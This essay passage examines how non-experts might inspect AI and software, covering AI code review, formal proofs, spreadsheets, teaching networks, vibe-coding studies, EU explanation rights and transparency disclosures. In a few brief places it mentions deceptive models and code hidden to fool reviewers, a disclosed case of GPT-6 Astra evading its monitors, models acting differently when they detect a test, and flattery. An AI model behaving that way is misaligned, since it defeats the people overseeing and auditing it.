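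Segerie and Gédéon assume, as a working hypothesis, that the model isn't trying to deceive its reviewers. That is a large assumption for a plan meant to avoid trusting opaque models. Strict style rules help a little. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, requires nearly every loop in a program to have a limit that a checking tool can confirm. This keeps a program from running forever, but style rules like this wouldn't catch the income rule, which contains no loop and violates none of them.

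Telling the reviewer what the code must never do helps much more. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs in which software breaks a rule it was meant to follow, often one that nobody wrote down. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs. Its code review found 11 of the bugs when it had to work out the rule for itself and 20 when the researchers told it the rule.

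The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 without being told, but recent models could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025 without seeing any code. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised. All the bugs were accidental, and one hidden on purpose would presumably be harder to find. Still, the gap between 11 and 20 is large. A reviewer asked whether the lender's code disadvantages recent immigrants is much more likely to notice the income rule than one asked whether the code looks all right.

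AI reviewers also raise false alarms, which people have to sort through. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 possible security flaws, of which its staff had checked about 6,000. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports, and of the 34 he went through, 19 weren't security flaws.

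### Reading the property instead of the proof

If nobody can read all the code, a person might instead read a short statement of what the code must do, and have a computer check a proof that it does. The statement is called a specification. For the lender it could be:

for any two applications a and b that differ only in birthplace, decision(a) = decision(b)

An auditor can test whether birthplace affects the decision on as many pairs of applicants as she likes, but she can't try every combination of income, debts and savings. A proof covers them all, for example by showing that no part of the code leading to the decision uses the birthplace. Each step of the proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and a program called a proof checker checks every step, regardless of who wrote the proof. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out that a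 language model can therefore write nonsense without doing harm, because the checker will reject it. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review the code.

Until recently, writing mathematical proofs about how software behaves took experts years, so hardly anyone did it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks. Programmers already had tests that feed these libraries many varied inputs to see whether they crash. For 239 such tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that the program would exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. No amount of testing could have shown this,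 because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 750,000 for each test. Someone reading a line a second would need more than eight days without sleep to read the proof for one test. Nobody has to, because the proof checker, Rocq, has already checked the proofs. But the guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs in a simplified model of one kind of computer, and in some cases to code that Claude had first repaired. It also covers only whether a program will crash, so software that refused every applicant born abroad could pass.

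VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* describes a more ambitious use by one of Theorem's customers, which had a 1,500-page description of what its software should do. Theorem's system produced 16,000 lines of code, which the customer put into use without reading them. The customer relied instead on a specification of a few hundred lines and an automatic check that the code matched it. This leaves far less to read, but someone still has to check that the specification faithfully condenses the 1,500 pages.

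Specifications can be wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) examined an encryption library by Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified software, and reported that part of the specification computed a different function from the official standard. The error dated from the first version, in August 2024. A complete proof would only have shown that the code matched the faulty specification. The project had told the checker to accept that part without proof, but its status page listed it as verified.

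Other errors lie outside what a proof covers. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes tested a compression program that someone had proved correct in Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. Across 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the proved code, but they found one in the software that Lean programs need to run. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* warns that users still have to trust the proof checker, the compilers and any unverified code around the proved part. These gaps matter, but they are much smaller than the whole program, and many people share the same checkers and compilers and can look for faults in them.

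Mathematicians can check a proof by computer without understanding it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean's checker has several independently written versions, which are unlikely to share a bug. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich accepted that the computer had confirmed the proof, but told the Associated Press, "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet" (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026).

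Similarly, a rejected applicant could know for certain, from a proof that the lender's code meets its specification, that a different birthplace wouldn't have changed the decision. No explanation or readout can guarantee that. But the proof wouldn't help her predict the decision or find out what to change. Proofs may also make code less readable, since they remove one reason to keep it tidy. A researcher at the security firm zkSecurity already has AI agents write programs directly in assembly, a language close to the processor's instructions, along with Lean proofs that the programs are correct.

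Proofs also work only for properties that someone can state exactly. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* observes that the most useful specifications are mathematically clean and describe a system with a clear boundary. A rule like "Don't flatter the user" meets neither condition. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that proofs apply to fully specified systems of rules, and the physical world is not such a system. The household robot's makers might prove that its arm never moves faster than a set speed, but they could not prove that the robot will never hurt the dog.

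A specification can require the wrong property even if it states that property exactly. The rule that discounts the income of people with less than five years of local records satisfies the lender's specification because it doesn't use birthplace. A lawyer who read only the specification would correctly learn that birthplace never affects a decision, and might stop there. She would have to read the code, or have someone read it for her, to find out why so many of her clients were recent arrivals.

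## Tools that anyone can learn

Perhaps many more people could inspect AI systems if the systems were more like spreadsheets. A lawyer who can't read a lender's code may still have built a spreadsheet to track her clients. She probably never took a course in it. She typed in a list, copied a colleague's formula, and later changed it to suit her.

A tool is learnable to the extent that it costs little to start using, offers a gradual path from using it to changing it, and keeps its working parts visible. A tool can have one of these properties without the others:

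| Tool | Cheap to start | Gradual path to changing it | Visible working parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Yes | Only as far as standing instructions | No |
| Drag-and-drop website builder | Yes | Yes, up to a point | No |
| Large open-source program | No | No | Yes, to people who read code |
| Spreadsheet | Yes | Yes | Yes, one formula at a time |

A chat window is about as easy to use as software gets, since a user has to learn very little to get a result. But it is hardly learnable, because she can't get far if she wants to learn more. After a thousand conversations, she may phrase her requests better, but she hasn't seen any of the parts that produce the replies, and nothing she can do in the window leads her to them. Designers often make software easier to use by hiding its parts, which can make it less learnable.

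### From Logo to malleable software

The mathematician Seymour Papert and his colleagues created the programming language Logo in 1967 so that children could program computers. A child types FORWARD 100, and a "turtle" on the screen moves and draws a line. To draw a square, she types:

REPEAT 4 [FORWARD 100 RIGHT 90]

Suppose she then wants a triangle. She knows that its corners measure 60 degrees, so she types REPEAT 3 [FORWARD 100 RIGHT 60], and the lines don't meet. The turtle has turned only 180 degrees and needs 360 to end up facing the way it started, so each turn has to be 120. She can work this out because the turtle does exactly what she wrote, which makes the wrong drawing good evidence of what is wrong with her program. In *Mindstorms* (1980), Papert argued that finding and fixing mistakes like this is a large part of learning. A child who asks a chatbot for a triangle gets one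 without having to think about angles.

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich argued for convivial tools, which anybody can easily use, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose themselves. The telephone was one of his examples, although few callers know how a telephone exchange works. A chatbot might qualify too. Illich's ideal is therefore a poor guide to whether people can inspect a tool, though it explains why they might want to control one.

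Later systems tried to let people change software while using it. *Malleable Software* (Litt, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), an essay from the research lab Ink & Switch, describes several. Smalltalk, which Alan Kay's group at Xerox developed in the 1970s, stored a user's data together with the code that acted on it, so the user could open either. HyperCard, a 1980s Macintosh program for making stacks of linked cards, had five levels. People could only read at level 1, but levels 2 and 3 let them edit text and pictures, level 4 let them add buttons and links, and level 5 gave them a full programming language. The levels made HyperCard easy for beginners without permanently hiding anything from them.

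The essay takes its main design rule from a 1990 paper by Allan MacLean and colleagues, who wanted a "gentle slope" where each increase in what a person can change requires only a little more skill. A sudden jump in the required skill is a cliff. For example, installing a browser extension takes a click, but making one means leaving the browser and writing a program. Publishing a program's source code doesn't remove the cliff, since even changing a button's colour in a large open-source project can take considerable expertise.

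Going from using a language model to modifying it is particularly hard. Anyone can write a prompt, but retraining a model takes specialists and a great deal of computing power, and there are few options in between. Two attempts to add one are TalkTuner, which lets users control what a chatbot assumes about them, and Clarity, which lets them turn concepts up and down.

Litt and colleagues want software to be malleable, meaning that anyone can adapt it with minimal effort. They wrote their essay on the idea in their own malleable editor. When the draft grew too long, one of them had an AI assistant write a tool to count the words in each section. This took a few minutes, and he could share the tool with a co-author by sending a link. But they doubt that AI coding will make other software malleable, because an assistant can write a new program far more easily than it can change a closed one.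 For example, even an excellent coding assistant wouldn't let a rejected loan applicant inspect the lender's software.

### Millions of readers and many errors

Spreadsheets are the great success of end-user programming, in which people who aren't professional programmers make or change the software they use. As Litt and colleagues point out, everyone who opens a spreadsheet has the full editor. A person can start by changing a number, then a label, then a formula. If learning in small steps and seeing the parts were enough for people to catch mistakes, spreadsheets should contain few.

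They contain many. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets on their own, and on average 3.9% of the cells were wrong. If errors occur independently at that rate, the chance that a spreadsheet with n such cells contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.039)ⁿ

The chance of at least one error is 55% for 20 cells and 98% for 100. Real spreadsheets may differ, and *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* argues against applying laboratory error rates to them uncritically, because people work under different conditions outside the laboratory. It adds that most laboratory studies of how well people find errors did not train them to do so.

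Seven audits of spreadsheets in actual use found errors in 24% of 367 files overall. But 273 of those files came from a single 1992 audit, which found errors in only 11% of them. The most recent audits used better methods and found errors in at least 86% of files. The often-quoted figure of 94% is a weighted average of audits published since 1995. These figures count a file as faulty even if it has only one error, so they don't show that 94% of spreadsheets give badly wrong answers, though most of the audits reported only non-trivial errors.

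The audits covered different files, but much of the gap between 11% and 94% probably comes from how thoroughly the auditors looked. If so, many errors were in formulas that people could read but either didn't read or read without noticing anything wrong.

A spreadsheet also makes it easy not to look, since a cell displays its result and shows the formula only when someone selects it. Suppose the lender puts its four-question scorecard into a spreadsheet, with an applicant's points in cells D2 to D5, and a clerk enters the total as

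=SUM(D2:D4)

The formula leaves out the last question, which takes off a point for savings. The lender approves scores of 1 or less, so it now wrongly refuses two of the 16 kinds of applicant. One kind has savings and nothing against them except a recent missed payment. The other has savings, a new job and high debts. Anyone in the office with a reason to check could find the mistake with one click and fix it by changing a 4 to a 5, but every total on the screen looks reasonable.

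Having more people check for errors helps, though perhaps not as quickly as one would expect. According to the Society of Actuaries (2008), the spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko found that groups of four detected errors at a rate two-thirds higher than people working alone, while working in pairs made no significant difference. People often miss their own errors but are good at seeing other people's, and different people notice different kinds.

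### Small networks to train and take apart

Several tools let non-experts train a small neural network and see how it behaves. The simplest is Google's Teachable Machine, which runs in a web browser and requires no code. A user creates a class called "mug" and holds a mug up to her webcam while the page takes pictures. She then takes pictures without the mug for a second class and presses a button to train the model. Once it is trained, the page shows in real time how strongly the model favours each class.

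If her hand appears in every picture of the mug, the model may have learned to recognise the hand. She can find out by holding up an empty hand, and fix the problem by adding pictures of her empty hand to the second class. This is real inspection, because she chooses the question and can check the answer. But her pictures train only a small final part of the model. A much larger network, which Google trained beforehand, first turns each picture into a list of numbers, and that network is as opaque as any other.

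The AI Toolkit (AITK) lets readers see every layer of a smaller network. *AI Toolkit* (Ho, McErlean et al., 2025) describes a set of notebooks, which are web pages that mix explanations with short pieces of code the reader can run and change. In the first, readers train a network to recognise digits drawn on a grid of 6 × 6 squares. The notebook displays each layer as a row of grey boxes, so readers can watch the activations change as they try different drawings. They then give the network a checkerboard pattern, which it may confidently classify as a 4.

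The network classifies the checkerboard as a digit because its ten possible answers are all digits. In the next experiment, readers replace the zeros in the training data with random patterns labelled "not a digit" and train again. The new network usually rejects the checkerboard, though the experiment is only partly successful. Many readers had expected a network never to make mistakes, and were surprised that training the same one twice could give different results.

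Instructors at five American universities and colleges used AITK in humanities courses, where students had help at hand. Ho and colleagues also watched 17 people, including six novices, use it without a teacher. About half needed help finding the right notebook. Some weren't sure whether they were supposed to understand the code, and others skipped some of it and couldn't interpret the resulting error messages. Afterwards, 87% agreed that they understood their topic better, but nobody tested their understanding.

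NeuroViz shows the training itself. In one of its examples, a network learns to tell three species of iris apart from four measurements of the flower. Green pulses carry the measurements forward to an answer, and red pulses carry information about the error back. Each weight then changes by a rule of this form:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is how fast the error grows as the weight increases. If a weight is 0.45, the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.45 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.43. With four inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and three outputs, the network has 4 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 21 connections, few enough for a patient viewer to follow every one.

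Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) compared NeuroViz with six other tools in a study of 31 graduate students. NeuroViz had the highest usability score, 81 out of 100, but the difference from TensorFlow Playground, an older Google tool that scored 78, was not significant. Transformer Explainer scored 67. The students had five to seven minutes with each tool and took no test of what they had learned. All of them had already studied neural networks, so the study provides little evidence about non-experts. One participant said a newcomer "wouldn't necessarily understand what was going on".

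### Whether a small network teaches people about a large one

None of these evaluations tested whether understanding a small network helps people understand a large one. Some lessons ought to carry over because they concern training, which works in much the same way at any size. Someone who has trained a network on badly chosen pictures knows why it matters whose loans a lender used to train its model. The checkerboard example also shows that a network can give a confident answer to a question that makes no sense.

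Other lessons may mislead. Understanding a chatbot takes a different kind of work from following all 21 connections in the iris network, though someone who has done that could reasonably expect it to take only more patience. Large models represent things by combinations of many neurons, and developers train them further to follow instructions and please their users. This training can give them a tendency to flatter, which the iris network lacks. A small network also has a simple task with known answers, so its user can tell when it is wrong, which is often impossible when she asks a chatbot about her loan.

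A small experiment could settle this. One group would spend an hour with AITK and another would read an article about AI. Both would then predict what a chatbot does in situations they hadn't seen, such as a question about an invented law, or the same loan application with a different birthplace. If the AITK group predicted no better, its members would have learned only about small networks.

### Programs whose makers can't read them

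AI coding assistants have made it much easier to start building software. In vibe coding, a person describes the program she wants, the assistant writes it, and she runs it to judge the result. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a woman with no programming background made an app for managing school trips, working entirely in Romanian. She wrote a specification, tested the app and got its bugs fixed. The assistant made significant mistakes, but without expert help she ended up with an app that she and her colleagues needed.

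When something breaks, people who can't read the code have few options. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mentions a user who pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the assistant. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 blog posts, forum threads and similar sources, found that people often skipped testing or left it to the AI, and that some could build software but not debug it. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 vibe coders, found that non-coders and professionals had broadly similar views of the quality of the code. It concludes that vibe coding spreads the ability to build software more widely than the ability to evaluate it.

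An assistant can explain its code in plain language. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested whether such explanations are enough for marketing and sales staff with no professional experience of programming or data science to assess an AI's work. The AI had written and run code to answer eight business questions about a television company's sales. Participants saw only a description of what the code did and found, and the researchers had checked that the description was accurate. Every task carried a note saying that the AI often made mistakes, and the three people who did best received a bonus.

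The ten people in the first survey found a variety of flaws, but none that nearly all of them caught. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales had ignored holidays, although they worked in marketing. In another task, the AI had to find out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. Five of the ten noticed that it tried only $1,000.

A second survey showed 18 people the AI's method as separate steps. Eight of nine people who saw only the steps caught the pricing mistake, compared with four of nine who also saw alternatives to each step, perhaps because the extra technical detail distracted them. But on four other tasks, people found the most flaws when they had the alternatives. The groups were small, so the differences between layouts are uncertain. The low overall rate of finding flaws is more worrying, because these people had faithful explanations,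 a warning and a reason to try hard, and users of an ordinary assistant may have none of these.

### What programmers understand of code an AI wrote

Most other trials recruited people who could program, so their results are probably better than non-programmers would achieve. A little training doesn't seem to be enough. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, recruited 32 students who had completed one introductory course. The students read what a function was meant to do and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read AI-written code for the function and predicted what it would actually return.

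One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. Given "cab" and "dog", it should return "bac" and "god". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it returned "cab" and "dog". Half the tasks used faulty code, and the researchers told students to expect this. The students got all three outputs right in 59% of tasks when they worked from the description, but in 32.5% when they worked from the code. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the answer the code was meant to produce, instead of the one it did produce, at least once. They seem to have assumed that the code did what the description said. This is also the easiest mistake for a non-expert to make with a program she asked for herself.

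Experienced people also understand code less well when an AI writes it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short piece of code themselves and produced another with an AI model. The researchers planted errors in both, and in a third piece the participants had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the code they had made with AI and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. After adjustment for experience and other factors, finding an error took about 33, 42 and 87 seconds respectively.

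The AI saved people about ten minutes of programming on average and added only half a minute to their search for errors, so it was worth using for a task this small. People searched their own code faster partly because they remembered it. They said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI's code. One participant who had checked the AI's code only by running the tests called it "a problem for my future self", and several expected the gap in search time to grow in larger programs.

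In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their own code, seeing only a few excerpts of it, and then extended the game without the agent.

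Students who used the agent initially built a better game than those who used the chatbot, but understood it substantially less well. The gap in understanding was more than 0.8 standard deviations, so the average agent user scored below roughly four-fifths of the chatbot users. When the agent users extended their games, the results were not much better than the chatbot users', although they had started from better code. They reported understanding their code less well but still preferred the agent.

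Part of that test depended on memory, such as questions about which functions the code contained, and people remember better what they have typed. The gap also didn't appear in questions about how changing a piece of the code would affect the game, which come closest to what an inspector needs to know. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that agent users don't know what is in their code than that they can't reason about it when they see it. *VibeJam* (2026), which describes the platform the trial used, reports a similar split in a small pilot. People answered 87.5% of questions about the features of their AI-built websites correctly, but only 62.5% of questions about the functions in the code, where guessing would have got half right.

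How people use an AI assistant may matter as much as whether they use one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 experienced Python programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. Its average quiz score was 50%, compared with 67% for the other group, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without the assistant had run into more errors and fixed them themselves.

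Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had worked:

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
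| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. But a larger experiment by Contractor and Reyes, described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), had similar results. In it, 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had earlier had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had it generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. The paper also reports trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who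 had asked for solutions instead of hints.

An assistant can therefore help people understand code if they use it to learn. But in the trial with the web game, 79% of prompts to the agent simply copied in the requirements. The models in these trials were much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which improves the programs but also gives people fewer reasons to look at the code.

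### From learnable tools to inspectable systems

The hope that learnable tools will let non-experts inspect AI systems rests on a chain of claims, some much better supported than others:

1. *If a tool costs little to start using, many non-experts will use it.* Spreadsheets and chatbots both bear this out.
2. *If the path is gradual, many users will go on to change the tool.* This is plausible, given how many spreadsheet users write formulas. Most of them stop well before the top of the slope, and Litt and colleagues expect them to get help from others at that point.
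3. *People who change a tool come to understand it.* This holds for a child correcting a triangle in Logo. It often fails when a person asks an assistant to make the change, because she can get a better program without learning why it is better.
4. *People who understand a tool will find its faults.* Spreadsheets are the main evidence against this. Their makers usually know what the formulas mean, but many errors survive because nobody checks systematically.
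5. *AI systems can be tools of this kind.* A scorecard in a spreadsheet can be, and so can a small plain-coded system. A large neural network can't at present, because its weights mean nothing to a user who reaches them.

Better teaching might fix the third claim, and better habits might fix the fourth, but the fifth would still rule out chatbots. Tools with a gentler learning curve could let people change what a chatbot does, using controls like Clarity's, but users would have to trust that the labels on those controls were accurate.

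If a system is small enough, applicants can inspect it without all of them learning to read formulas. Litt and colleagues argue that a community needs only enough skilled people to help the rest, such as the one person in an office who is good with spreadsheets. A tenants' association with a few such members could open the lender's file, click on each total and find the missing row in an afternoon. They would need the spreadsheet itself, because a printout would show the totals without the formulas.

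## What developers must disclose, and who checks it on the public's behalf

A tenants' association can check a lender's spreadsheet only if the lender shares it, and few would do so voluntarily. In the European Union, a dispute over a phone contract has partly settled what a company must tell people it turns down.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in court records, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that this was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had sent CK a score and told her that it gave certain facts about her equal weight, but the judges found that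 this didn't explain how it had arrived at the score. The score also showed very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused because it thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. She took the city to court, and the court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert said the agency should disclose, among other things, the personal data behind the score, the formula, the value CK had received for each fact, and the ranges within which different facts receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the agency's answer.

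The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required this much. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation". Wachter and colleagues had found no binding right of this kind in 2017. A company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, however complex the calculation was. The Court reasoned that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest fully automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

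The Court said that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An applicant who receives only the loan scorecard's risk formula, "risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − score))", can't tell that she was refused the loan because of a missed payment. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The formula would still be useful to an expert working for her, so an agency would serve her better by sending both.

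The ruling does less to help people verify what a company tells them. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must let CK check its accuracy. The Court of Justice answered that the explanation must describe what the agency actually did, but it didn't require the agency to give her a way to check. CK noticed that something was wrong only because the agency had sent her a good score, which contradicted the refusal. If it had sent a low score and a plausible reason, she would have had no sign of a problem.

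A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. A judge or official may therefore be the only outsider who can compare the explanation with the calculation.

### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published by the Council of the European Union (2026) postponed most of them.

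| Article | What it requires | Who must do it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Make a high-risk system's output interpretable, and supply instructions covering its accuracy and limits | The developer, for the organisation using the system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| 50 | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, disclose deepfakes, and mark generated content so that software can detect it | Developers and organisations using the systems, for the public | 2 August 2026; for marking, 2 December 2026 if the system was already on the market |
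| 86 | Explain the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision | The organisation that made the decision, for the person affected | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The instructions required by Article 13 go to the lender, not directly to a rejected applicant. Article 50 requires that she be told she is talking to a chatbot, but not how it works. Only Article 86 covers her own case. It applies to decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output, so a lender can't avoid it by having a clerk sign the refusal. The GDPR's right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, although the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

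*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The article's wording is looser: people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). A lender might cite a missed payment without mentioning that it sets a higher income threshold for people born abroad.

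It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amending law didn't postpone it, so it falls under the Act's general start date, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives as 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027.

The Act covers high-risk systems already in use on the start date only if their design later changes significantly. A private lender that installs its software in November 2027 and never redesigns it could stay outside these rules indefinitely. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

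### What companies publish

Long before these laws, developers began publishing documents about their models. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a page or two on what a model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. The leading AI companies now publish system cards, which also cover the safeguards around a model and can run to hundreds of pages.

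A 300-page system card takes ten hours to read at two minutes a page. A loan applicant who read it all would still not learn how her lender used the model, because the card doesn't cover the lender's instructions and records. An official choosing a chatbot for a public office could look up particular risks, but would struggle to judge whether the tests were any good. Only researchers, specialist journalists and rival developers can make good use of a system card, and others mostly depend on their summaries.

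Adding a short list of the worst findings to the front of each card, with page numbers, would be better than shortening the cards. A company that cut its card to two pages might leave out a finding like the one OpenAI disclosed, that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measured how much companies disclose. They scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, of which 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. The companies fell into three groups:

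| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, perhaps because business customers, unlike ordinary chatbot users, can demand documents before signing a contract.

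The average overall score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, partly because the Index changed. Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those companies, the average would have been about 49. Some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

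The scores measure whether information is public, not whether a non-expert could use it. The first two editions measured whether companies described their models' risks in a way laypeople could follow, but none of the 2025 edition's 30 indicators about the model covers this. Wan and colleagues also found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their tests, and that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A high test result in a system card may therefore be partly due to the model having already seen some of the questions.

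Downloadable weights don't guarantee disclosure. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish weights but scored 32 and 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Levels of access

Developers choose which questions their documents cover. Outsiders who want to investigate other questions need access to the system, and their level of access determines what they can check.

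| Access | What an outsider can check | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Questions typed into a chatbot | How it answers her, and whether one changed detail changes the answer | How common the effect is, and which hidden instructions the company added |
| Thousands of questions sent by a program | How often birthplace changes a decision | How the model produces the difference |
| Activations | Whether the model represents birthplace, and whether altering that representation alters the decision | Which training examples caused it |
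| Weights | All of the above on a copy that nobody can change or withdraw, and how further training affects it | Whether the company serves the same version to the public |
| Training data and code | Whether past loans were unfair, and whether test questions were in the data | What the model learned from the data, unless she can also test it |

The step from typing questions to sending them by program matters more than it may seem. Suppose that an applicant's birthplace changes the decision in one of every 100 pairs of otherwise identical applications. The chance that an auditor sees at least one such case in n random pairs is

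1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a rule affects one pair of questions in 100, an auditor who types five pairs by hand has about a 5% chance of detecting it, and needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance. If the rule affects one pair in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000. A program can send that many in an afternoon if the company permits it, but an auditor who fears a lawsuit may not send any. One of the Index's indicators is whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against outsiders who test its models in good faith.

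Deeper access isn't always more useful. An auditor who only wants to know whether birthplace affects decisions can just compare pairs of cases that differ in birthplace alone. The model's internal activations help more when it might behave differently because it detects a test, since its answers could look normal. Training data helps the auditor find unfairness in the records the model learned from, which she might otherwise mistake for a flaw in the model.

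Outsiders can download models not far behind the closed ones. Mozilla puts the best open-weight model three points behind the leading closed model on one index, and estimates that open models usually lag by about four months. Much of what researchers learn from open models may also hold for closed ones, but someone with a complaint about a particular closed chatbot needs evidence about that chatbot.

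### Shared instruments

Even an open-weight model is hard to examine at home. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes of memory, several times what an ordinary laptop has. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service based at Northeastern University, addresses this by running large open-weight models on shared machines.

A researcher writes a short program that specifies a prompt and the activations to read or replace. The software turns the program into a plan and sends it to NDIF, whose servers already have the model loaded. They run the prompt, carry out the plan at the right layer and send back the results. Many people can share one copy of the model this way.

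NDIF removes the need for expensive hardware but not for programming. Lincroft and colleagues used it in their workshop with philosophy students, who had to read function definitions and chain commands together even to answer simple questions. One student produced more graphs than they could look at. PatchLens, the later tool in which users drag cells between grids of words, also runs on NDIF but needs no code. But any tool that runs on NDIF would stop working if NDIF closed or stopped hosting the model it uses.

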